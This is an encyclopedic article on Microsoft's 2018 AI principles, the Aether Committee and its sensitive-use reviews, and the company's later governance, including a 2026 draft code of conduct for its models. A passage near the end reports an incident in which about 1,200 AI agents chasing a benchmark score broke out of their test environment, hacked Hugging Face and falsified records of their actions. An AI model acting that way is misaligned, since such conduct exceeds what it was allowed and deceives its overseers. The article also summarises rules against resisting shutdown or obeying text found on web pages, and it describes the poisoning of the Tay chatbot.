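# Microsoft's 2018 AI principles and the Aether Committee

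## How Microsoft came to write AI principles and form a committee

Microsoft's AI principles are six standards for how the company should develop and use artificial intelligence: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They first appeared together in *The Future Computed*, a short book about AI and its effects on society, law and work that Microsoft published in January 2018. The book also describes the Aether Committee, an internal group of senior staff who study ethical questions about the company's AI and recommend what to do about them. Microsoft's chief executive had published a forerunner of the list in 2016, and the committee also predated the book.

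### The people and the products

Satya Nadella had been Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, and Brad Smith was its president and chief legal officer. Harry Shum, a computer vision specialist who had worked at Microsoft for twenty years, took charge of its AI research and products in September 2016. Eric Horvitz, who researched systems that learn from data and make decisions, directed the Microsoft Research laboratories and became Aether's chair. He was also founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a forum on AI ethics that Microsoft set up with Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and others.

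Shum's new group had more than 5,000 people when Microsoft (2016) announced it, and about 7,500 by the following July. The announcement divided the company's AI business into four parts: digital assistants, chiefly Cortana; intelligent features in applications such as Skype and Office 365; services that gave outside developers the same vision, speech and analytics capabilities; and computing power that anyone could rent on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

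The services matter most here because Microsoft supplied a component and the customer decided what to do with it. Developers could add ready-made image recognition or language understanding to their own software through a product line called Cognitive Services. Prism Skylabs, a customer Microsoft invited to a London event in July 2017, used these services to analyse video from businesses' existing cameras. Another invited customer, the travel technology company Sabre, was building a chatbot to change people's flight bookings. Australia's Department of Human Services had a Microsoft-based virtual assistant, Roxy, which helped officers process claims and in early use could answer nearly 80 percent of their questions.

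In a September 2016 interview, published by Quartz as *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on artificial intelligence*, Nadella largely declined responsibility for such uses but accepted it for flaws in Microsoft's own components. He said the company could not know every use its customers would find and would not act as their "censors". But if the image recognition itself was biased because of poor training data or design, he said, that was Microsoft's fault, as a software bug would be, and Microsoft would retrain the system. Aether later moved the company partly away from this position by examining what particular customers meant to do.

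### Tay and the list of 2016

By the time of that interview, a system entirely of Microsoft's own making had already failed publicly. On 23 March 2016, the company's research arm and Bing search unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it. Some deliberately fed it inflammatory statements, partly through a function that made it repeat what they typed, and it was soon posting abuse. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

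Nadella compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with traffic until it fails. Tay's users had flooded its corpus, the text it learned from, so that it learned the wrong things. He concluded that developers would have to build AI that could withstand this. He also wondered whether such a system should run on a different corpus, under observation, before its public release.

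Tay played some part in Microsoft's adoption of AI principles, but the company would have had reason to publish some even without Tay. In 2016 it was making AI central to its business, amid a loud public argument about whether AI threatened humanity. Nadella said that year that Tay had helped to ground the company in design principles he was already talking about. Accounts written years later, when the story had become settled, give Tay a larger part. *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* (Green and Lim, 2020) traces the 2018 principles to Microsoft's response to Tay. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* calls it a wake-up call for a company that until then had few internal processes to govern AI development.

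Nadella published his list on 28 June 2016, three months after Tay, in an essay in the online magazine Slate. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) gives the essay's title as "The Partnership of the Future". Cosmic Log's *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 laws of AI* (2016) counts six "musts" for AI and four for the humans living with it, so some accounts refer to Nadella's ten principles. Only the six for AI are relevant to the 2018 principles. The table shows each of the six, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*, beside the closest 2018 principle.

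| Nadella, June 2016: AI must… | Nearest principle, January 2018 |
|---|---|
| assist humanity and respect human autonomy | None; survives as the book's general aim of amplifying human ingenuity |
| be transparent | Transparency |
| maximise efficiency without destroying people's dignity | Inclusiveness, in part |
| protect privacy intelligently | Privacy and security |
| have algorithmic accountability | Accountability |
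| guard against bias | Fairness |
| (no separate item) | Reliability and safety |

Four items appear in both Nadella's list and the book's under nearly the same names, but the meaning of accountability changes. Nadella treated it as a property of the technology, which should let humans undo unintended harm. In the book, it is the duty of people who design and deploy AI systems to answer for how those systems operate.

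Reliability and safety is the new heading. Nadella had touched on the idea when he wrote that designers must plan for the unexpected, but in 2018 it became a separate principle. It covers attempts to change a system's behaviour by feeding it malicious data, which is roughly what happened to Tay. This is probably the clearest sign of that episode's influence on the final six principles.

The 2016 list included the sentence "The tech industry should not dictate the values and virtues of this future." None of the principles corresponds to it, but Smith and Shum make a milder version of the point in the foreword to the book, conceding that the people who create AI do not necessarily know best what role it should play in society.

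Nadella did not at first plan many formal procedures to go with his list. When Quartz asked what was concrete about it, he spoke of a "design sensibility" among developers, like the one that guides good user interfaces, and said he did not want to keep a scorecard.

### The founding of Aether

On 12 July 2017, at the London event where Prism Skylabs and Sabre were guests, Emma Williams, a general manager at Bing, announced that Microsoft would write an Ethical Design Guide for its AI products based on Nadella's list. Microsoft also said it was exploring new design principles, so the revision that led to the six principles was under way, or at least promised, half a year before the book. The first public news of the committee came the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017), it would be an advisory panel with members from every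 corporate division, chaired by Horvitz and reporting directly to Nadella.

A few days later, Horvitz (2017) wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* that the panel would work out best practices for researching, engineering and releasing AI, and would try to spot problems and potential abuses "before they start".

In a post on Microsoft's blog on the day of the event, Shum wrote that the company could not, and did not want to, "put the brakes on this speed of progress". A week earlier, Microsoft had reorganised its sales force to sell more AI and cloud services. An analyst who attended the event nevertheless gave some reason to doubt that the ethics panel was a sales device. He wrote in CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership* that ethics did not yet matter much to businesses choosing an AI supplier, but he thought Microsoft had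 to present AI in this way because people feared that it would destroy jobs. On that view, the panel's commercial value lay in making AI acceptable to the public and had little to do with winning particular contracts.

Sources disagree on when Aether was founded. Horvitz writes in *Aether Committee*, a page on his website, that he and Smith co-founded it in 2016, and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a 2020 fact sheet, gives the same year. Elsewhere Microsoft has said it launched the committee in 2017, the year also given by MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* and Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019). In March 2018 Nadella told staff that the company had established Aether, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up "significant sales" over AI ethics concerns* took his message as the announcement of a new body, which would date the founding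 to 2018.

Horvitz's page mostly resolves the question of when Aether began, since he also calls 2017 the committee's first year. So he and Smith founded Aether in 2016, it worked through its first year in 2017, and the public heard of it that July. The 2016 date comes from later accounts by Horvitz and Microsoft, however, and reporters in July 2017 described a panel that the company was only then creating.

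In 2017 and 2018 Aether stood for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research", and Microsoft often printed it in capitals. By the 2020 fact sheet, the full name had become "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research". Both names refer to the same committee.

### The book and its case for principles before law

*The Future Computed* was out by 17 January 2018, the date of a GeekWire report on it reproduced in *In new book, Microsoft cautions humanity to develop AI ethics guidelines now* (Currier, 2018). Smith and Shum explained in a blog post, also titled *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018), that they wrote the foreword and their teams wrote the rest, though people often credit the whole book to the two of them. The acknowledgements list 38 contributors, including Horvitz. The book covers policy as well as ethics, which reflects Smith's side of the company, legal and public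 affairs. The chapter containing the principles also advises governments on data, competition, liability and the timing of new laws.

Microsoft says that AI was already regulated in 2018. Laws on privacy, credit and employment decisions, health data and car safety applied to AI products whether or not they mentioned AI. So did negligence law, which makes people liable for injuries they cause by unreasonable conduct. But there was no body of law written specifically for AI. Smith and Shum thought one was bound to come. They expected the technology to mature first, then society to agree on principles, and then developers and users to work out best practices for following them. Governments would then be in a good position to write binding rules. Smith and Shum expected this to take more than a couple of years and almost certainly less than two decades.

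Microsoft took privacy law as its model. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published a report on the personal data that federal agencies were accumulating on computers. It proposed general principles, the Fair Information Practices, which did not depend on any one technology. Over the following decades, they helped shape American federal and state laws on personal information in education, healthcare and finance. They also influenced national laws in Europe and the privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Those guidelines fed into the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 and its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Microsoft infers that principles general enough to outlast the technology of their time are a sound basis for law, even where legislatures use them to write different laws, as the Americans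 and Europeans did.

One objection is that this order also delays binding rules. While society looks for agreement, companies go on selling AI under standards that they wrote, interpret and can amend themselves. The privacy precedent does little to answer this objection, because twenty-two years passed between the American report and the European directive. The Fair Information Practices also came from a government department, whereas the six principles came from a company that sold the products they covered. The book itself contains good evidence of what binding law can do. To comply with the GDPR, Microsoft had begun what it calls its largest engineering effort ever devoted to meeting a regulation.

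Smith and Shum anticipated the objection, at least partly. They reject the view that ethical principles and best practices are enough, calling it "unrealistic and even misguided". They argue that criminals will use AI, as they used the post and the telegraph, and that society will need new laws to deal with them. They write that it would be a mistake either to wait two decades before starting or to legislate before anyone understands the issues. In the meantime, existing law applies, with negligence law covering injuries.

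This answers the suspicion that Microsoft wants no AI law at all, but it does much less to address the concern that the law will come too late. Smith and Shum ask for a balance, but they offer no test of when the principles have become clear enough to legislate, and nobody in particular is responsible for deciding. Negligence law mostly works after the harm, when an injured person can show who behaved unreasonably. That is hard to show when neither a loan applicant nor the loan officer can see why a system scored the applicant as it did. The book also recommends negligence as the best standard for AI, not merely as a stopgap.

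Microsoft did not keep strictly to its own timetable. By 2019, barely a year after the book, it was calling for regulation of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Tech giants and civil society seek to institutionalize AI ethics* described the company as relatively aggressive in doing so.

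## What each of the six principles asks for

Chapter 2 of *The Future Computed* sets out six principles. Four of them require AI systems to treat people fairly, work reliably and safely, respect people's privacy, and avoid excluding anyone. Microsoft calls the other two, transparency and accountability, foundational because it considers them essential to making the first four effective.

Suppose a bank's AI system scores women lower than men with the same finances, which violates fairness. Discovering this takes some knowledge of how the system produces its scores (transparency), and somebody must have the duty to fix it (accountability). A system with neither could still be fair by luck, but nobody could be confident that it was. Transparency and accountability are therefore foundations for checking and correcting a system, but they do not by themselves make it fair or safe.

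### Fairness

Microsoft writes that AI systems should treat everyone in a balanced way and should not affect similarly situated groups differently. For example, patients with similar symptoms should get the same medical recommendation, and applicants with similar finances should get the same loan recommendation. But two applicants can have the same income and different savings, or live in districts with different default rates, and Microsoft does not say which of these differences a bank may take into account.

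AI systems can be unfair because their training data leave people out, as when a facial recognition system is trained only on adult faces and then fails on children. More representative data will not always help. A hiring system trained on employment records may correctly learn that most software developers are men, and favour men for that reason.

Microsoft's remaining example concerns people who misunderstand a system's output. If 1,000 loan applicants each have a predicted 70 percent risk of default, and the predictions are right on average, 700 will default and 300 will repay. A loan officer who reads the score as "bad credit risk" and refuses them all turns away 300 people who would have repaid. Microsoft says this may be unfair.

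But a bank that understood the score perfectly would probably refuse them too. Call the profit on a repaid loan *g* and the loss on a default *l*. Lending to all 1,000 makes money only if 300*g* > 700*l*, so the profit on a good loan must be more than about 2.3 times the loss on a bad one. On ordinary loans the loss is larger than the profit, because the bank earns some interest if the borrower repays and can lose much of the principal if the borrower defaults. The refusal also treats all 1,000 applicants alike, as the principle requires. Microsoft describes nearly a third of them as predicted good risks, but the system has predicted only that about 300 will repay, not which ones.

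The example mostly shows a misread score. The same misreading would do more harm at a lower score. An officer who refused 1,000 applicants with a 10 percent risk would turn away 900 good payers, and the bank would lose money if the profit on a repaid loan exceeded a ninth of the loss on a default. To show unfairness, the example would need a difference between groups. For instance, the 300 good payers might be mostly recent immigrants whose foreign credit history is missing from the system's data, or the bank might accept men at 70 percent and refuse women.

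To address bias, Microsoft proposes diverse design teams, subject-matter experts, human responsibility for consequential decisions, and better techniques for finding bias in data. It does not say how large a gap between groups is too large.

Within weeks of the book's publication, *Gender Shades* (2018) reported such a gap in one of Microsoft's own products. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial face analysis from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ could classify a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, so that the set had plenty of women and men with both darker and lighter skin. Microsoft's system was wrong about 6 percent of the time overall, but it made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The other two systems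 each misclassified more than 34 percent of darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent. This suggests that public exposure pushed Microsoft to improve, though the comparison is imperfect without earlier rates for Amazon and Kairos. The photographs were also known by then, and a good result on them does not guarantee the same accuracy on other faces. Still, the audits provided a numerical test for "treat all people fairly," which the book had not done.

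### Reliability and safety

A reliable and safe system does what its designers intended in normal conditions, in unexpected ones and under attack. A system can treat everyone alike and still fail to do this. Microsoft gives the example of a system that finds misplaced objects but works poorly in dim light, and wants designers to test it in dim rooms as well as typical ones.

The reliability and safety principle overlaps with privacy and security, since both deal with attackers. Reliability and safety covers attacks that feed a system bad data, as Tay's users did, while privacy and security covers attacks that steal the personal data it holds.

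Microsoft's main example is a research system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The system learned from past records that people with asthma died of pneumonia less often than other patients, so it rated them as low risk. The records were correct, but asthma patients died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that sent them home because of the rating would have denied them that care.

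Ordinary testing would probably have missed this. Developers usually check a model on records held back from training, and those records would have shown the same low death rate. The model predicted what happens to asthma patients who get prompt care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen without it. A recommendation to turn these patients away would have followed the data, although Microsoft writes that it would have run counter to the data. Noticing the problem took people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

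Microsoft accordingly wants subject experts involved in both design and operation. Its other recommended steps are:

- evaluating training data and models, and sharing known weaknesses in the data;
- documenting and auditing how systems operate;
- explaining how a system works overall, including its training failures, when it informs consequential decisions about people;
- working out when a system should ask for human help, and how it can hand over control intelligibly;
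- giving users an easy way to report problems.

The step on handing over control is the least developed. Returning control of a car to its driver one second before a crash does little good, but Microsoft sets no minimum warning time and lists handover as a subject for further research. None of the steps includes a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate for release. This is understandable in advice meant to cover both object detectors and hospital software, but a team could follow every step and still release a system that fails often.

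### Privacy and security

Under the privacy and security principle, companies should handle personal information according to privacy standards and protect it from theft. A company can also violate customers' privacy without any theft, for instance by using their medical questions to choose advertisements without their consent. Microsoft therefore wants companies to record when and on what terms they collected data, and to audit who uses it.

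Microsoft acknowledges in the same chapter that developers also want as much relevant data as they can get, which complicates protecting privacy. The company asks governments to open public datasets to machine learning and to avoid rigid rules about sensitive information. It argues that a name in a company directory needs less protection than the same name in an adoption record. It defends privacy partly on practical grounds, since people who do not trust a company will not share the data its AI needs.

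Microsoft hopes that technology will ease this conflict and names several techniques, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results calculated from a dataset. The formal definition compares two datasets that differ only in one person's records. For any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set from one dataset must be at most *e*^ε times the probability from the other, where the designer chooses the number ε. If ε is 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent, so the results reveal little about whether any particular person was in the data.

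Another technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so a cloud provider can return an encrypted answer without reading what the customer sent. Microsoft also recommends separating data from details that identify people, though it accepts that someone may be able to match the two again.

None of this removes the conflict. The noise that differential privacy adds makes results less accurate, especially for small groups, so it can hide unfair treatment of a minority. An audit like *Gender Shades* needs information about gender and skin type that a cautious privacy team might prefer not to hold. In the loan example, differential privacy could protect the past borrowers whose records trained the system, but not the new applicant, whose finances the bank has to examine. Microsoft does not rank the principles for cases where they conflict.

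### Inclusiveness

Inclusiveness is easy to confuse with fairness. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI*, which uses a later wording of the principles, puts quality of service, availability of resources and stereotyping under fairness, and the empowerment of communities around the world under inclusiveness. For example, a loan system that scores blind applicants lower than sighted people with the same finances is unfair, while one whose application form does not work with screen-reading software excludes blind people from applying.

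The inclusiveness principle is clearest about accessibility for people with disabilities. Microsoft cites live transcription, text prediction and Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to people with low vision. The app reads signs, recognises products and counts currency. One of the engineers who built it lost his sight at age seven. American and European law already required much technology to be accessible, so this part of the principle partly restates existing duties.

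In a passage of the book that now looks dated, Microsoft writes that AI does the most good when it combines "emotional intelligence and cognitive intelligence". Its example is a personal agent that checks what the user means and adjusts to the people, places and events that matter most to the user. Microsoft expects people to use and trust AI more when these interactions succeed.

By 2026 Microsoft had come to see some of the same features as risks. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that combine open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft says it is concerned about emotional dependency and misplaced trust. By then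 people were asking its Copilot assistant about their health, and nearly one in five of those conversations involved someone assessing their own symptoms. Microsoft's safeguards for consumer products include age-based access, parental controls and responses designed for users who mention self-harm.

This is not quite a reversal, because what the book called emotional intelligence mostly meant understanding the user, and a system can remember a person's family without pretending to have feelings. But in 2018 Microsoft counted growing use and trust as benefits and did not warn that a user might trust or depend on an agent too much. The 2026 report calls the principles "durable" across successive kinds of AI. Inclusiveness has lasted partly because its wording is loose enough to fit both the earlier enthusiasm and the later restrictions.

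Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, has another reason for avoiding human-like behaviour. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that an AI system trained to think it may be conscious and have rights would be much harder to control. He also objects that if developers train a model to express uncertainty about its own consciousness, its doing so is no evidence that it is conscious. The objection is sound, but by the same reasoning, a model's denial that it has feelings is no evidence that it lacks them if it was trained to deny them. Suleyman states flatly that AI is not conscious, though he concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled. The Sensitive Interactions Policy does not require that claim to be true, since a user can become dependent on a chatbot whether or not it feels anything.

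### Transparency

Transparency means that people should be able to understand AI systems, especially those that influence decisions about their lives. Microsoft argues that publishing the algorithm rarely helps. Most modern AI relies on deep neural networks, which work by arithmetic on a very large number of values adjusted during training. Someone who read a network's code and values would not find the reason it refused a particular loan stated anywhere in them.

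Microsoft instead asks designers to describe the key elements of a system, including how it uses data, as clearly and completely as they can. It also suggests checking whether a simpler model could replace one that is hard to explain. This would matter most in cases like the pneumonia system, where a doctor who can read the model's rules might spot the one about asthma.

Microsoft wants people to understand how a system contributed to decisions about them, but the information it recommends is mostly about the system as a whole. A general description of a loan system may satisfy a regulator, but it does not tell a rejected applicant which fact counted against her or what she could change. The principle also does not ask companies to let outsiders test their products. Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by submitting photographs and counting the errors, without having Microsoft's algorithm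 or an explanation of it.

### Accountability

Transparency lets people find out what a system does, and accountability determines who is responsible for it. A bank could publish a thorough description of its loan system without giving applicants anyone to complain to.

Microsoft's accountability principle applies to the people who design and deploy AI systems. Microsoft recommended that they borrow practices from healthcare and privacy, periodically check whether those practices work, and set up internal review boards, such as its own Aether Committee. Three months later, Microsoft's *AI is built on trust* (2018) added that accountability applies during a system's design and for as long as it is in use.

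The principle does not specify how responsibility is divided. Suppose Microsoft designs and supplies a component, a bank builds it into a loan system and deploys it, and a loan officer follows the system's advice and wrongly refuses someone. In its discussion of fairness, the book adds that people should be primarily accountable for consequential decisions that AI informs, which seems to point to the officer. But all three are arguably responsible, and each could blame the other two.

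The book says even less about consequences. The accountability principle names no penalty, no officer who must act, no deadline for a correction and no appeal for the person harmed. The closest the book comes is relying on negligence law for injuries, so it specifies no consequence for an engineer who ignores the principles without injuring anyone.

### Principles for people and rules for a model

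Microsoft words every principle except accountability as a statement about what AI systems should do, but in practice they are all instructions to people. The face analysis product, for example, could not read or follow an instruction to treat darker-skinned women fairly, so its developers had to change the product.

Language models can follow instructions, so a company can write rules for the model itself. Microsoft AI published a draft of such rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. The code covers the division's own MAI models. Microsoft AI uses "humanist" to describe advanced AI that works on particular problems, within limits, in the service of people.

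Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a product on the model), then the user's preferences. Text that the model finds on a web page or receives from another AI system has no authority by default. The model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, users and operators cannot override the red lines, which include bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model should fail a task rather than meaningfully violate the code to finish it.

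Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) describes this last rule as an attempt to prevent events like a recent incident at OpenAI. Suleyman recounts that roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to get the highest score they could on a benchmark, broke out of their test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and falsified records of what they had done. Under the rule, an MAI model in the same position should accept a lower score. Microsoft's reliability and safety principle would apply to the people involved, who built an environment that failed to contain the agents and ran them without their usual safeguards.

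A model is not accountable just because it has rules to follow. The draft rejects legal personhood for AI, and operators take responsibility for using the models appropriately. This divides responsibility somewhat more clearly than the 2018 principle does, at least between Microsoft and its customers.

There is no evidence yet that the code works. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not using the draft to train its models when it published it. The company planned a revised version for late 2026 to guide development from 2027. Hennis notes that the draft does not guarantee how current models perform.

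Gibson and Claims Journal both describe the draft without mentioning the six principles. This is only weak evidence that the draft doesn't cite them, since a short news report could easily leave out a citation. The draft clearly overlaps with some of the principles. Its shutdown rules fit under reliability and safety, and its ban on concealment fits under transparency. In 2018 transparency required designers to describe the system, and the draft now also requires the model to leave its reasoning visible. Fairness and inclusiveness have no obvious counterpart among the red lines that Gibson lists.

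The code also covers much less of Microsoft's business than the six principles, which are supposed to apply to all of the company's AI work, whichever model it uses. The code does not apply to other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. One of the MAI models is built into GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, and the code would govern that model but not the rest of the product.

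## What the Aether Committee did and what it could decide

Aether was an advisory body and could not order a product team to follow its recommendations. In its first years it also ran Microsoft's reviews of risky AI projects, which gave it more influence than a purely advisory body would have had. The Senior Leadership Team, made up of the chief executive and other top executives, made the hardest decisions. In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, and Aether continued to advise.

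| | Before the 2019 handover | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on new questions | Aether | Aether |
| Writing company-wide rules | No dedicated body; Aether made proposals | Office of Responsible AI |
| Reviewing sensitive projects | Aether | Office of Responsible AI, at first with Aether's help on difficult cases |
| Deciding the hardest cases | Senior Leadership Team | Senior Leadership Team |

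### Members and working groups

Aether's members came from inside Microsoft. Horvitz describes them as specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy. In 2020 IT Pro listed people from engineering, sales and research, and a representative of the Office of the Chief Economist. The mix was useful because salespeople know what customers want to do and engineers know whether the system can do it. Neither account mentions anyone whose job was to represent the people customers would use the systems on, such as loan applicants.

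Working groups with expert co-chairs did much of the detailed work. Jessica Cussins Newman of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity reported seven in a 2020 case study, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*. A Microsoft training course lists six, so the number has probably changed. Newman interviewed Horvitz, the committee's chair, for the study, so her account of the committee comes partly from him.

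Each working group developed tools and advice for engineers on its own subject. The Sensitive Uses group also examined individual projects, which gave Aether most of its practical power.

### What counts as a sensitive use

In 2017 the Sensitive Uses group proposed criteria for deciding which projects needed a special review before deployment. As Horvitz gives them, a proposed product or service is a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of any of the following:

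1. "causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual";
2. having "a consequential negative impact on an individual's legal position or life opportunities";
3. "restricting, infringing upon, or undermining the ability to realize an individual's human rights".

The second criterion covers a person's legal status, such as being a parent, a citizen or a person with a disability, and their legal rights, for example in a criminal case. It also covers access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, and the terms on which people get them. The bank's loan system discussed under fairness would clearly qualify. The human rights in the third criterion include privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

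Meeting a criterion leads to a review rather than a ban. Because the criteria include misuse, reviewers must consider what customers could do with a component as well as what Microsoft designed it for. Nadella had largely declined that responsibility in 2016.

"Significant probability" has no number attached and is ambiguous for products with many users. Suppose a system has 10 million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously injured by it. The expected number of injuries is 10, and if the injuries are independent, the chance that at least one person is hurt is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 percent. A reviewer might let the system through after considering the risk to each user separately, but would send it for review after considering all the users together.

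Horvitz calls the definition "remarkably stable", which is true of the subjects it covers, but the threshold varies between versions. In 2020 IT Pro also listed anything involving the public sector. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the potential to restrict someone's human rights is enough, with no mention of a significant probability. Its examples include systems that prioritise access to healthcare, safety alerts in factories, and cameras with computer vision in public spaces, which could discourage people from assembling.

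### How a case moved through the committee

Under the early process, the Sensitive Uses group studied each flagged project in detail, compared it with earlier cases, and wrote guidance for the product team and the company. It took difficult and novel cases to the main committee, whose members discussed them and refined the group's conclusions. When a case raised an unresolved question, Aether gave the Senior Leadership Team a summary, the results of both discussions, and often several options with their trade-offs.

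Precedent gave Aether more power than its formal role suggests. Once it had settled one case, the same reasoning could settle similar ones without the executives looking at them. Horvitz also writes of "potential gating", meaning that the reviewers might hold a project back. But Aether could review a project only if somebody recognised a sensitive use and reported it.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, part of an online course for other organisations, describes a real case. The case dates from after Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, when Aether still helped with difficult reviews. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

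A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through a central reporting tool. The report went to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules. The Champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the account team and the customer to assess the risks. They sent the uses to Aether's Sensitive Uses group, which reached a separate conclusion on each.

The group refused to support the traffic stops. It considered the technology too immature to prevent serious harm, such as the arrest of the wrong person, when the system made mistakes. Microsoft adds that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often. The customer dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problem.

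Microsoft first describes this request as a check on drivers' identities, but then describes the use that the group refused as a search for "persons of interest". The difference matters because a search compares each face with many others. Suppose police have a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false match for a driver who isn't on the list is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 percent. Verifying a prisoner's identity takes only one comparison, with the record of the person he is supposed to be. If the system fails to recognise him, a guard can check another way.

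The group allowed a proof of concept for the two prison uses on the condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and Microsoft and the customer exchanged feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. These conditions deal with errors and the gradual expansion of the system. They don't address consent, even though a prisoner can hardly refuse to take part.

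Microsoft writes that the working group "took separate decisions" on the three uses, and does not mention the main committee or the Senior Leadership Team taking part. In this case, an advisory group effectively decided what the company would sell. But the customer accepted the refusal, so the case does not show whether the group could have upheld it if the customer or a sales team had fought it.

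### The Office of Responsible AI takes over

Horvitz writes that Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. IT Pro dates the office to 2018 but reports that Natasha Crampton had led it since July 2019, which fits Horvitz's date better. Crampton had previously been Aether's chief counsel.

The two accounts also differ on the reason for the change. Horvitz presents it as further formalising work that Aether had started. IT Pro reports that Aether's limits had become clear, because it promoted fairly vague principles and had no power to create or enforce policy. Both explanations are plausible. A committee that meets to discuss hard questions is poorly suited to handling a steady flow of cases, and advice has little effect if product teams can ignore it.

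The new office took over the Sensitive Uses reviews and Microsoft's work on public policy. It also worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into requirements for product teams. Crampton called her office the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory function. In 2020 she told IT Pro that the Standard had been in pilot for almost five months and that she expected it to cover the whole company in 2021. So for at least two years after *The Future Computed*, much of Microsoft had principles and an advisory committee but no detailed rules in force.

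According to Microsoft, the Senior Leadership Team still made the final decisions on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters, so the office did not have the final say on those either. The Champs, who do this work on top of their full-time jobs, inform decision-makers but do not police them.

Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that by May 2023 Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council meets quarterly and is made up of corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), each member is accountable for how their own group follows the company's AI policies. Microsoft also reports regularly to a committee of its board.

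The vice presidents on the council can order their own divisions to change a product, a power Aether lacked. But they are also responsible for releasing products, so they have more reason than a researcher to accept a risk.

A permanent team in the Office of Responsible AI now runs the reviews, and a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from research, policy and engineering helps with complex questions. The panel seems to do much of what Aether's working group did in the facial recognition case.

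One of the team's cases was Smart Impression, a tool that uses a language model to draft the summary of a radiologist's report. The main risk was that a draft would not match the findings. The team issued requirements, and the developers left the feature off by default and required radiologists to review and approve every draft before it entered a patient's record. They first tested it on 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures show that the tool was useful, but not that the drafts were correct, since a busy radiologist may approve a draft without noticing an error.

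Microsoft now settles some questions by written rule before any review. It keeps a list of restricted uses, and a team may not deploy an AI application for a use on the list. Microsoft expanded the list to cover practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes at length how it reviews sensitive uses that are not restricted, but it does not identify who decides if the reviewers and a product team disagree.

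### What Aether produced

Aether's most lasting product is probably the review process, which has continued even though the committee no longer controls it. Newman found that Aether also helped write Microsoft's internal policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense.

Some of its work was for engineers. In March 2020, as VentureBeat reported, leaders at Microsoft Research released an AI ethics checklist developed with Aether and nearly 50 engineers from a dozen organisations. Involving engineers from outside Microsoft made sense because the six principles give developers little guidance for their daily work. A checklist can make a team consider a problem at the right time, but it cannot make the team answer honestly or delay a release.

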